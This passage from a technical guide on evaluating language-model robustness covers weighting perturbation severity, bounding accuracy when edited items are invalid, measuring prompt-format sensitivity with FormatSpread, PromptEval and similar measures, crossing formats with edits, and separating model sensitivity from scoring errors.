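| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.275 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 1.19 |
| 0.1 | 13.5 | 7.34 |
| 0.05 | 35.5 | 21.42 |

The result matches the published 21.4. The lightest degree has half of the total weight, and the next has a quarter. Because the lightest degree also has the highest score, it accounts for about 83% of the result. The calculation does not use the clean score of 95.3.

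In Chen and colleagues' formula, a smaller β gives more influence to lightly edited texts, because the lightest degree has weight 1 − β. For the row above, β = 0.2 gives 30.6 and β = 0.8 gives 9.6. The paper mistakenly says that a smaller β puts more emphasis on heavily edited texts and would therefore suit high-stakes uses. That would be correct if the calculation ran from light to heavy edits. Anyone who follows this advice for a high-stakes system will weaken the test.

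The average-case scores for the same typos show a smaller discrepancy. The formula gives 83.1, but the published figure is 82.7. Starting from V₀ = 0 and applying the update to every degree, including the heaviest, gives the published figure. With seven degrees and β = 0.5, that calculation would give a model that got everything right a score of 99.2 instead of 100.

Golsefid weights the levels in the opposite direction. If cᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and mᵢ is the measured change in the text, then

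$$\text{Stability} = \frac{\sum_i c_i m_i}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

Suppose a model scores 90%, 80% and 50% on equal numbers of texts with changes of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Its plain average is 73.3%, its Stability is 64.4%, and its score under RobTest's formula with β = 0.5 is 77.5%. Neither weighting reflects how often users make each kind of error. Stability also gives the most weight to the levels where invalid texts are usually most common, so it depends heavily on Golsefid's validity checks.

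Golsefid also reports a Collapse Point, the lowest level at which accuracy drops below 80% of the clean score. Four models reached it at different levels in different families, which a single average would not show. But without a validity check, invalid items alone can cause a collapse. If a model scores 95% on clean texts, its threshold is 76%. If the correct answer has changed in 25% of the texts at some level, a model that answers every text correctly scores 75% against the old answers and appears to collapse.

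Chen and colleagues suggest a better idea for future work, using the human validity figures as weights. For the typos above, the four levels with both a model score and a human figure give a weighted worst-case score of 21.1, close to the original result. However, weighting only reduces the influence of levels with low validity, and the invalid items remain in each level's score.

### Stop at a floor and bound the accuracy

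A simpler approach is to stop raising the severity when too many texts become invalid:

1. Before running the model, state the lowest acceptable valid share, such as 90%.
2. Have people check a random sample of edited texts from each family and level, as described in the previous section.
3. Raise the level until the valid share falls below the floor.
4. Report model scores only for the levels that passed, with the valid share beside each.

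If a 90% floor is applied to RobTest's human figures, unlimited typos would stop at degree 0.1 and single typos at 0.3. Synonyms and syntactic rewrites would fail at the lightest degree tested, so the tester would have to improve those edits before using them. The heaviest levels of many published scales would probably fail too. For example, *Noise-Response Calibration* (2026) shows a film review at four severities from 0 to 1, and corruption and masking quickly erase the words a classifier needs.

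If people have checked every text, the tester can remove the invalid ones and score the rest. If they have checked only a sample, the accuracy on valid items is uncertain, but it has limits. Let A be the accuracy on all edited texts, scored against the original answers, and v the valid share. If a is the accuracy on valid items and u is the share of invalid items that the answer key marks as correct, then

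$$A = va + (1-v)u.$$

Since u lies between 0 and 1,

$$\frac{A-(1-v)}{v} \;\le\; a \;\le\; \frac{A}{v},$$

with any value below 0 or above 1 clipped to that limit. With A = 0.70 and v = 0.86, the bounds are 0.651 and 0.814. If the model scored 0.80 on the clean texts, this test has not shown that valid edits lowered its accuracy at all, because the true figure could be 0.81.

Before clipping, the distance between the bounds is (1 − v)/v, where v is the share of valid texts. That is 5 points when v is 95%, 11 points at 90% and 25 points at 80%. A tester can use this to choose the floor for v. To detect a drop of 5 points, the tester needs v to be above 95% or has to check every item.

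Knowing why the texts are invalid can narrow the range. If the edits changed the answer, a good model gives the new answer, which doesn't match the old key, so u is near 0 and the true accuracy is near the upper bound. If the edits made four-option questions unanswerable, the model may guess, so u is about 0.25. In the example, that gives an accuracy of 0.773. These values of u are assumptions, so the report should also give the full bounds.

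The valid share also has a sampling error. If 86 of 100 checked texts are valid, the true share could plausibly be from about 78% to 91%. Using 78% widens the bounds from 0.651–0.814 to 0.615–0.897.

The bounds show how much of an accuracy curve is informative. The next table applies them to RobTest's average-case scores for unlimited typos, with a clean accuracy of 0.953.

| Degree | Accuracy | Valid share | Bounds on valid items |
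|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.901 | 0.96 | 0.897 to 0.939 |
| 0.1 | 0.845 | 0.94 | 0.835 to 0.899 |
| 0.3 | 0.655 | 0.26 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.569 | 0.06 | 0 to 1 |

At the two light degrees, the model seems to have lost accuracy even on valid texts, although this does not account for sampling error. At 0.3 and above, the curve contains no usable information about valid texts. These ranges are probably too wide, because the annotators checked only successful attacks, which tend to include more invalid texts than the full set.

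Worst-case scores need much stricter checking. RobTest generates at least 100 versions of each text at each degree, and a single wrong answer makes the whole text count as a failure. If 1% of versions were invalid, independently of one another, only 37% of texts with 100 versions would have no invalid ones. The bounds apply to a worst-case score only if v is the share of texts for which every version is valid.

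An accuracy curve is also easier to interpret if every severity level uses the same texts and each level keeps the edits from the one below. The difference in accuracy between editing 10% and 20% of the words then comes from the added edits, not from a new random choice of words.

### Why level 3 of typos is not level 3 of paraphrase

The same level number can mean different things in different perturbation families. In RobTest, degree 0.3 means 30% of words for typos and synonyms, but a distance between sentence embeddings for syntactic rewrites. At that degree, all the successful edits with single typos were valid, compared with 20% of those with synonyms and 6% of those with syntactic rewrites. Golsefid uses one formula for most families but sets different boundaries between levels for each, so a level 3 typo and a level 3 paraphrase may change different amounts of text. Even if they changed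 the same amount, one could be harder to read than the other. A claim such as "the model handles paraphrases better than typos" needs a scale on which people have rated both.

Nguyen and Zang's work comes closest for character errors. An LLM judge gives each edit probabilities for the five levels of their scale. With p̃ₖ as the probability of level k and m as the number of characters in the reference text, the severity of an edit and of the whole text are

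$$s_i = \sum_{k=0}^{4} \frac{k}{4}\,\tilde p_k, \qquad \text{semCER} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i s_i.$$

If every edit had a severity of 1, the result would be the ordinary character error rate. Readers gave "strategicallv" for "strategically" an average rating of 0.20, and the judge gave it 0.25. A lookup table gave 0.59 because it used only the change from "y" to "v", not the sentence. A single wrong letter in an agency's name, such as "ACFD" for "AGFD", can be much worse because the reader has no way to notice the error.

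Readers of English, Vietnamese and Chinese each rated about 85 single edits. When Nguyen and Zang sorted these edits by the judge's severity scores, the top tenth contained 81 to 92% of the damage in the readers' top tenth. When they sorted by each edit's share of the ordinary error rate, the top tenth contained 29 to 55%. But for whole lines of text, a plain error rate that ignored case, spaces and punctuation matched readers' ratings at least as well as the severity scores did. Testers can therefore use the severity scores to choose which edits to inspect, and the plain error rate to grade a whole text with many typos. The scores may not carry over to another language. The judge rated a wrong accent almost harmless in Spanish, but in Telugu it rated one nearly as serious as a wrong letter.

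*Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (Seth, Stureborg and colleagues, 2023) provides a human-rated legibility scale for another family of perturbations, which replace letters with similar-looking symbols. Its models reached an F1 score of up to 0.91 (1 is perfect) when predicting whether people could read an altered text, and they picked the more legible of two versions 86% of the time. Neither this scale nor Nguyen and Zang's covers paraphrases.

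Human raters may disagree about severity. For *T-IMPACT* (2026), three people graded the severity of 500 manipulated combinations of images and text. Their average exact agreement was only 17%, though they often chose neighbouring levels. That task concerned misinformation, which is probably harder to grade than legibility. The instructions also matter, because people often miss errors in normal reading (*Character-based Surprisal as a Model of Reading Difficulty*, 2019), and raters told to look for errors may find a text harder than users would.

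A tester who needs comparable levels can calibrate them on a small scale. For typos and paraphrases of hotel reviews, the procedure could be:

1. Prepare several strengths of each family and remove the invalid texts.
2. Show readers two edited reviews at a time, one from each family, without the originals, and ask which is harder to understand. Vary which original each comes from.
3. For each strength of typo, find the strength of paraphrase that readers choose as harder about half the time.
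4. Give the matched strengths the same level number, and repeat the comparison with new readers and new reviews.

Some strengths of one perturbation may have no equivalent in another. For example, a fluent paraphrase may never be as hard to read as a review with typos in half its words, so the paraphrase scale would end at a lower level. This matching should exclude dialect transformations, because dialect density does not measure severity.

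Without calibration, the report should give each family its own curve and units, such as "typos in 10% of words" or "paraphrases that keep less than half of the original words", and should not average or compare families by level number.

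## Vary the prompt format

The edits described so far change the task text, which for the hotel classifier is the guest's review. In most products, users write that text, and a developer writes the prompt format around it once. The developer can't prevent typos in the reviews but can choose the format's separators and field names, and often does so without testing alternatives.

### What can vary in the frame

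| Part | One version | Another version | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | Review: … | Review - … | A hyphen before a number can look like a minus sign |
| Casing | Review | REVIEW | Change the field name, not the review itself |
| Layout | One field per line | Both fields on one line | The fields must stay easy to tell apart |
| Field name | Review | Guest comment | "Complaint" would suggest a negative answer |
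| Option labels | A and B | 1 and 2 | The instruction and answer key must change too |
| Option order | Positive first | Negative first | The answer key must follow the options |
| Instruction | Label the guest's opinion of the staff | Decide what the guest thinks of the staff | Check the meaning, as with any paraphrase |
| Solved examples | Two reviews | Two other reviews | New examples give the model new information |
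| Output format | One word | A JSON object | The software that reads the answer may fail |

Separators, casing and layout are the safest parts of a prompt to vary because they can be changed without changing the wording. Varying the examples is the least safe, since a model that does better with a different pair may have learned something useful from the new examples. A test of formatting should therefore keep the examples and their order fixed.

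### How FormatSpread works

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, introduced FormatSpread, a program that estimates how far a model's score moves across equivalent formats. It builds formats from a grammar, whose two main rules are

$$B_1(d,s,f) = f(d)\,s\,\langle\text{text}\rangle \quad\text{and}\quad B_2(X_1,X_2,c) = X_1\,c\,X_2.$$

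The first rule makes a field from a descriptor d, a casing function f, a separator s and a slot for text. The second joins two or more fields with a spacer c. For the hotel classifier, take the descriptors "Review" and "Opinion of staff", leave their casing unchanged, and use a colon and a space as the separator and two vertical bars as the spacer. The result is

`Review: <text> || Opinion of staff: <text>`

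A further rule covers lists of options, with labels such as (A), [A] or Roman numerals.

Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and the same descriptors. FormatSpread can therefore turn the format above into `REVIEW - <text>` on one line and `OPINION OF STAFF - <text>` on the next, but it can't replace "Review" with "Guest comment". If two separators match in the original format, they change together. The full prompt consists of the instruction, any solved examples and the new item with its answer left blank. The examples and the new item use the same format.

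If m(pᵢ, D) is the model's accuracy on dataset D with format pᵢ, the spread is

$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i, D) - \min_i m(p_i, D).$$

Scoring 320 formats on 1,000 items each would take 320,000 model calls. FormatSpread saves most of them with Thompson sampling, a method for deciding which of many uncertain options to try next:

1. Give each format a probability distribution over its possible accuracy, based on its results so far.
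2. Draw one random value from each distribution.
3. Take the format with the highest draw and run it on a small batch of items that it hasn't had yet.
4. Add the right and wrong answers to that format's record, which narrows its distribution.
5. Repeat until half the budget is gone.
6. Spend the other half in the same way, but take the lowest draw each time. The results from the first half still count.

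The search soon stops testing mediocre formats. With 320 formats and 51,200 calls, the true gap between the best and worst formats it picked was within 1 point of the full spread. Dividing the calls equally among the formats came within 4 points.

A simpler test with a handful of formats doesn't need this search, but it has to account for sampling error. If ten formats all have a true accuracy of 80% and the tester scores each on a different set of 200 items, the best and worst scores will still differ by about 9 points on average. Using the same items for every format reduces this error. Scoring the best and worst formats again on fresh items gives an estimate of the gap between them that isn't exaggerated by having selected the extremes.

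### The results from 2023

Sclar and colleagues tested LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. With 320 formats, LLaMA-2-70B reached a spread of 87.6 points on one task, which is larger than the study's best-known figure of 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-3.5, which was scored with a different method, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.2.

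One task was to sort short passages into four kinds of stereotype. Deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. With the colons, accuracy was far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model probably kept choosing the same wrong labels.

The format could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in another format 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both differences were statistically significant. Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another, so no single format is neutral for comparing models.

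A tester also could not improve a format step by step. Sclar and colleagues made two small changes in a row and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did so about a third of the time, as it would if the accuracies were in random order.

A spread is hard to interpret without knowing how many formats were tested. Going from 10 to 20 formats would raise the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks, so two studies that test different numbers of formats can report different spreads for the same model.

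### From two extremes to a distribution

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, varied the wording of the instruction instead of its layout. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write about 5,000 paraphrases and tested 20 models on 39 tasks, collecting 6.5 million responses. On one task, T0pp ranked first of 11 models with one instruction and ninth with another. Changing "Write a word that excludes the letter" to "Write a word that lacks the letter" raised Flan-T5-XL's accuracy from 19% to 81%, but lowered the smaller Flan-T5-large's from 54% to 12%. The published scores for this task are all multiples of 1/26, which suggests that it has one item per letter of the alphabet. With so few items, small differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but differences this large are unlikely to be.

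Mizrahi and colleagues recommend different summaries for different readers. A developer who will use one instruction needs the maximum, checked on new items. Someone comparing models in general needs the average. Their combined score multiplies the maximum by one minus the gap between the two:

$$\text{CPS} = \text{Max} \times \bigl(1 - (\text{Max} - \text{Avg})\bigr).$$

On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B had a maximum score of 0.74 and an average of 0.17, which give a combined score of 0.32. Ranked by its maximum alone, it would have tied for first place.

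A tester can estimate the average across instructions with no more model calls than an ordinary test by drawing one random instruction for each item instead of running every instruction on every item. Mizrahi and colleagues did this for OpenAI's models and repeated it 20 times. They also found that leaving in the 10 to 16% of paraphrases that a human checker had rejected barely changed the models' ranking. Bad paraphrases can still affect a robustness test, because they can lower every model's average without changing the ranking.

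Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimate the whole distribution of scores with a method called PromptEval. It assumes that the probability of a right answer depends on how helpful template i is, θᵢ, and how hard question j is, βⱼ:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}.$$

The tester runs a small sample of template and question pairs, chosen so that each template and each question appears about equally often. PromptEval fits its statistical model to these results, predicts the missing ones and averages all the results for each template. On MMLU, it accurately estimated the scores of 100 templates with only as many model calls as it takes to run two in full. It can estimate the median template score with few calls but needs more for the extremes. Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the 5th percentile as the score for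 a user with no skill at prompting, and the 95th as the score for an expert.

Their MMLU data also show that averaging over subjects can hide the effect of format. Across the whole exam, the 15 models had fairly small spreads, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. But within single subjects, most models had an average spread of around 10 points. Changing the prompt can also affect LLM judges. When Maia Polo and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini 100 versions of a judging prompt, the ranking of four similar models changed in 36% of them.

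Testers can also reuse existing results from *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025), a large dataset of model predictions on standard benchmarks under many prompt variations, including changes to delimiters, answer labels and instruction wording.

### Measures for individual answers

Like overall accuracy, spread does not capture flips that cancel out. If a model gets only the first half of a test right in one format and only the second half right in the other, the spread is zero even though every item has flipped.

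Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, address this with PromptSensiScore. For each question, they compare every pair of prompt variants and average the difference in correctness:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j} |Y(p_i) - Y(p_j)|}{n(n-1)/2},$$

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and n is the number of variants. The final score is the average of S over all questions. With 12 variants, a question that the model gets right 11 times scores 0.17, and one that it gets right 6 times scores 0.55. A model that is wrong every time also scores 0, so accuracy belongs next to this figure.

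Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, leave correctness out altogether. Their index measures how much the probability of a response changes when another version of the prompt replaces the one that produced it. If yⱼ is the response to prompt xⱼ and Lⱼ is its length in tokens, then

$$\psi = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \frac{1}{L_j} \left| \log \frac{P(y_j \mid x_i)}{P(y_j \mid x_j)} \right|.$$

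Suppose a classifier gives the single-token answer "negative" to two versions of a prompt, with probability 0.9 for one and 0.6 for the other. The answers agree, but ψ is 0.41 because the probabilities differ. POSIX can therefore detect changes that haven't yet caused an error. However, it requires token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

| Measure | What it shows | What it misses |
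|---|---|---|
| Spread | Gap between the best and worst format | Flips that cancel out |
| Average over formats | Expected score in a format drawn at random | How much the formats differ |
| PromptEval quantiles | Score in a typical, poor or good format | Which answers change |
| PromptSensiScore | How often two variants differ in correctness | Changes from one wrong answer to another |
| POSIX | How far the probabilities of responses move | Whether the responses are right |

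POSIX found that on multiple-choice questions, changing the template had the largest effect for all eight models tested. On open-ended tasks, paraphrasing had the largest effect for six of them. Adding a single solved example reduced sensitivity in both POSIX and PromptSensiScore. This is compatible with FormatSpread's finding that examples do not eliminate the spread.

Evidence on model size is mixed. According to the abstract of *ProSA*, larger models are more robust, but the 7-, 14- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen1.5 had similar sensitivity when the prompt contained no examples. Sclar and colleagues also found large spreads at every size.

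Predicting which wordings will fail would save effort, but current methods do this poorly. Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, collected 11,469 questions with nine rewordings each. On the trivia questions, the best method correctly predicted whether a model would get the answer right only about 66% of the time. Asking the model itself was worse, because it either predicted success nearly every time or was close to guessing.

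### Results from 2026

In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) tested four models on seven question-answering tasks with five frames, collecting 140,000 responses. The frames ranged from a plain question to a strict JSON format, and the index is the spread in scores across them. Averaged over the tasks, it was 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B, 22.1 for Mistral-7B, 55.4 for Gemma-2-9B and 76.3 for Phi-4. Prompt length doesn't explain these differences, since the average index hardly changed when Mehta kept only prompts of nearly equal length. However, much of the spread came from replies the scoring software couldn't read, and all four models date from 2024.

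*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) compares questions that have a correct answer with questions about opinions and values, using models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. It defines consistency as the share of prompt variants that produce the model's most common answer to a question.

| Change | Objective questions | Belief-style questions |
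|---|---|---|
| Option order | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout, casing and separators | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling errors | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Average | 0.849 | 0.787 |

The consistency figures for option order are suspiciously low. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly in every order would have a consistency of at least 0.8. Kamal and colleagues say they mapped substituted labels back to the original options, but they don't mention shuffled options when describing this step. If the software compared letters, a model that chose the same option after it moved would be scored as inconsistent, and one that always answered "A" would get a perfect consistency score.

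The main result holds without the option-order row. The averages are then 0.910 for objective questions and 0.863 for belief-style ones, which narrows the gap from 6.2 to 4.7 points. Layout accounts for the largest remaining difference. A single answer to a question about values is therefore weak evidence of a stable opinion, even when the wording stays the same.

Newer models can also be sensitive to prompt format, though there is less evidence about them. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) includes a legal classification task with 154 items, about half of which have the answer "yes". With a standard prompt containing solved examples, GPT-5.4 answered "yes" to 98.7% of the items, so its accuracy can't have been much above 50%. With a simpler prompt and no examples, it answered "yes" to 45.5% of the items and got 92.9% of them all right. This is only one task, and the two prompts differ in more than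 layout, but the result shows that a recent model can look incapable of a task because of the prompt.

### Making a model less sensitive

Developers can train a model on several formats of the same question. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, converted 11,842 multiple-choice questions into true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended versions, with three paraphrases of each. Changing the question type alters the prompt much more than changing a separator. A model counts as solving a question in a given format if it answers at least two of the three paraphrases correctly.

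They trained GLM4-9B in several ways. In the mixed condition below, 30% of the training questions appeared in all four formats and the rest appeared only as multiple choice. The last condition used the same amount of training data, but all of it was multiple choice.

| Training | Solved in at least one format | Solved in all four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 12.1% |
| All questions in four formats | 92.2% | 19.6% |
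| Mixed, questions chosen at random | 90.4% | 17.0% |
| Mixed, most format-sensitive questions | 90.2% | 17.8% |
| Multiple choice only | 81.6% | 12.1% |

The variety of formats therefore mattered more than the amount of training, and expanding 30% of the questions brought most of the benefit. Choosing the most format-sensitive questions helped GLM4 slightly but gave no clear advantage with Llama-3.1-8B. The larger GLM4-32B solved 26.0% in all four formats before this training, more than the 9-billion-parameter model did after it.

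Liu and colleagues define robustness as the second column divided by the first, which is a weak measure because guessing inflates the first. A model that guessed independently on every true/false and four-option question would solve about 58% of items in at least one format. A better comparison uses only the questions the model solved as fill-in-the-blank, where guessing rarely works. Before training, the model solved 49% of those in all four formats. Full multi-format training raised this to 60%, and multiple-choice training raised it to 53%. Consistency still improves by this measure, but training on a single format also produces a smaller gain. On a separate benchmark, full training raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.2 points, depending on the format.

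In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) tried to make models less sensitive to prompt wording by changing how training updates are combined. When a model trains on several phrasings of one instruction, each phrasing produces its own gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters. For 57% of parameters, at least two phrasings pushed in opposite directions, and averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of the total update. Sadrieh's two methods resolve these conflicts before combining the gradients. When training adjusted all of a model's parameters, the methods nearly halved the variation in results for individual examples, with little loss of accuracy. Without these methods, training on more phrasings raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce that variation.

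Another option is to rewrite the prompt. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) scored responses to 12,000 instructions and ten rewrites of each. Instructions with higher average scores also had less variable scores. They call this a scaling law, but some link is inevitable, because one failed response among eleven lowers the average and increases the variation. In a more practical result, a program that adds technical terms and explicit directions to prompts reduced variation on coding tasks by 40.7%. Some of those directions, such as a request for bullet points, change the task, so a tester can use such a program to improve a product's prompt but not to generate equivalent formats.

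### One set of edits, two robustness figures

The numbers in this table are invented. They show one model's accuracy on the same hotel reviews, before and after adding the same typos, in two equivalent prompt formats.

| | Clean | Perturbed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format A | 80 | 74 | 6 |
| Format B | 72 | 71 | 1 |
| Average | 76 | 72.5 | 3.5 |

A tester would report a drop of 6 points using only format A, but a drop of 1 point using only format B. The model looks more robust in format B, yet it is still more accurate on the perturbed reviews in format A. The drop may be smaller in format B because that format already causes errors on the harder reviews, so there are fewer correct answers that typos could change.

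The difference between the two drops, 5 points here, is the interaction between format and perturbation. If it were zero, a tester could measure the drop in one format and apply it to the others. Sadrieh's results give reason to doubt that this is usually safe. On average, 54% of the variability in results for individual examples came from the specific combination of template and example. Formats that help some examples and hurt others can also change which examples a typo turns from right to wrong.

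Choosing the format can also bias the measured drop in score. If a tester tries ten formats and keeps the one with the best clean score, that score is partly luck. The perturbed score benefits less from that luck, so the drop looks too large. Choosing the format on a separate set of items avoids this.

### Cross the formats with the edits

The remedy is to run every edit in every format. With F formats, E kinds or levels of edit and n items, a full crossing takes

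$$F \times (E + 1) \times n$$

model calls, where the extra 1 is for the clean text. With 300 items, a budget buys this many formats:

| Model calls | Clean text and 1 edit | Clean text and 3 edits | Clean text and 6 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 12,000 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 48,000 | 80 | 40 | 22 |

Ten formats and three edits are a sensible starting point for a general claim about a model. Ten formats drawn at random have a 65% chance of including at least one from the worst tenth. The chance is 41% with five formats and 88% with twenty. If the budget allows only one or two formats per edit, it is better to test fewer edits in more formats than to report six robustness figures that may all depend on one separator.

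Testing more formats improves the estimate of the average drop, but comparing the drops in two particular formats requires more items. Suppose 300 reviews are tested in each format. In format A, typos turn 30 right answers wrong and 12 wrong answers right, a drop of 6 points. In format B, they turn 15 right answers wrong and 12 wrong answers right, a drop of 1 point. These are the drops in the table. If the errors in the two formats are independent, the difference of 5 points has a margin of error of about 5 points, so it could be due to chance. With 1,200 reviews, the margin would be about half as large.

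When testing every item in all twenty formats takes too many model calls, the tester can give each item two formats chosen at random. With 300 items, each in one clean and three edited versions, this takes 2,400 calls instead of 24,000. All versions of an item must use the same two formats, or the measured drop will include differences between formats. This design estimates the average drop well, but each format gets only about 30 items, too few to find the worst one.

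Testing is simpler for a product with a fixed prompt. Sclar and colleagues accept that one format can be enough for people building a system around a model. These developers need to measure the drop in the format they will use. They should still test the edits in a few alternative formats before settling on a prompt, and repeat the test if anyone changes the prompt or the model.

Whatever the design, readers need its details to interpret the result. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends publishing at least the exact template, the decoding settings, the rule for ordering items, the number of prompt variants and how their scores were combined. A report on a crossed test should include the full table of scores by format and edit as well as the average. With two formats, for example, an average drop of 3.5 points could be 3.5 in each, or 6 in one and 1 in the other.

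## Separate model sensitivity from scoring errors

Every score in a table of formats and edits depends on a procedure that decides whether a response is correct. A new format often changes how a model words its answer. If the procedure doesn't recognize the new wording, it marks correct answers as wrong, and the tester records a scoring error as a loss of accuracy.

### Three ways to score an answer

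**Likelihood scoring** compares the probabilities the model assigns to the permitted answers, usually the option letters, as the next token after the prompt. The most probable option counts as the answer, even if the model would have generated something else.

**Pattern matching** extracts the answer from the model's written response with a fixed rule, such as "take the letter after 'answer is'". It fails when the model words its answer in a way the rule doesn't cover.

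**An LLM judge** receives the question, the correct answer and the response, and decides whether the response matches the correct answer. It can handle varied wording but makes its own errors, such as accepting wrong answers.

Suppose the hotel classifier has to choose between "A. Positive" and "B. Negative". In a format that asks for a single letter, the model replies "B", and all three methods mark the answer correct. In a format that doesn't, it replies "A clean room but unhelpful staff, so the answer is negative."

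| Method | What it finds | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood scoring | "A" is the most probable first token | Wrong |
| Pattern: letter after "answer is" | No letter | Usually wrong |
| Pattern: first capital A or B | The "A" in "A clean room" | Wrong |
| LLM judge | Negative | Right |

With any of the first three rows, the tester would record a flip, although the model gave the same answer twice.

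### How likelihood scoring and pattern matching fail

Likelihood scoring can fail unnoticed, because the software often rescales the options' probabilities to add up to 1. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, measured the options' total probability before rescaling. Their prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked whether 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 out of 100 readers would get it right. Qwen3-4B nearly always began by answering the quoted question. The five numbers had a median total probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, but the software still returned a forecast.

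Averaged over three Qwen3 models, these forecasts were no better than chance at separating the questions a reader got right from those the reader got wrong. Their AUC, the chance that a correctly answered question gets a higher forecast than an incorrectly answered one, was 0.49. Starting the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the options' median probability above 0.99 and the AUC to 0.62.

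A missing space can cause a similar failure. The prompt templates for Mistral and Falcon left out the space before the answer, so the most probable next token was often a space rather than an option. Adding a space to each option can also cause errors. In one case, it made all the options begin with the same space token, so a score based on that token couldn't distinguish them.

Before using likelihood scores, a tester should check in every format that the options together hold at least half of the probability, that their first tokens differ, and that the model's unrestricted reply starts with one of the options. Like POSIX, these checks need token probabilities.

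Even on ordinary multiple-choice questions, a model's most probable answer letter may differ from the answer it writes. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Look at the Text* that the two differed on 10% of questions for Mistral-7B and 57% for Gemma-7B. Gemma's accuracy on MMLU was 30.2% when scored by the most probable letter and 50.8% when scored by its written answers.

Pattern matching fails most visibly when the format requires a strict structure. When Mehta asked Phi-4 for a JSON object without Markdown, 85.3% of its replies began with a Markdown code fence. The software could read an answer in only 2.8% of the replies, and accuracy was 0.7%. Mehta also cut off every reply at 24 tokens, although one of the five formats required reasoning before the answer. Across all combinations of model, task and format, the correlation between accuracy and the share of readable replies was 0.825.

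Other rules fail in less obvious ways:

- *Number formats.* *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examines a scoring function for mathematics problems in several languages. It treats a full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros that follow, so the German "1.000", meaning one thousand, would become 1.
- *Equivalent wording.* Word overlap gives "Fifty years" only half marks when the correct answer is "50 years".
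- *Wrong answers marked right.* *From Next-Token to Mathematics* (2024) gives the example "On day 2, Sally bought 9 dolls". If the correct answer is 2, the rule can pick out the 2 and mark the reply right, although the model's answer was 9.

### Is prompt sensitivity an artefact of scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that scoring errors explain much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They used six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. They tested only Llama 3.1 and the commercial models on one benchmark, NarrativeQA, because its stories were too long for the other open models. The multiple-choice templates differed in instruction wording, option labels and requested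 answer format.

They scored the answers with each benchmark's usual method and with an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The usual method was likelihood scoring for the three multiple-choice sets, word overlap for NarrativeQA and rule-based extraction for MATH. SimpleQA had no usual method apart from a judge.

With likelihood scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% (no better than guessing) to 90% across the templates, and the standard deviation was 0.28. With the judge, average accuracy was 90.3% and the standard deviation was 0.005.

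The next table shows how well the rankings of the same models agreed between templates under both scoring methods, where 1 means the same order every time. The last column gives the share of questions that one model got right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12, based on people's marking of its answers to 50 questions per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, usual method | Rank correlation, judge | Same correctness in all 12 templates |
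|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | – | 0.81 | 88% |

Adding the three commercial models raises the judge's correlation on GPQA to 0.90, but a ranking is easier to reproduce when some models are clearly stronger than others. Among the four open models, the order on GPQA changed considerably.

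The MATH result shows that stable scores don't require a judge. The scoring rules for MATH extracted the final answer, simplified it and checked whether it was mathematically equivalent to the correct one. They gave rankings as stable as the judge's, and accuracy varied little with either method. But the MATH templates also differed less from one another, since several had the same wording around the problem and changed only the solved examples.

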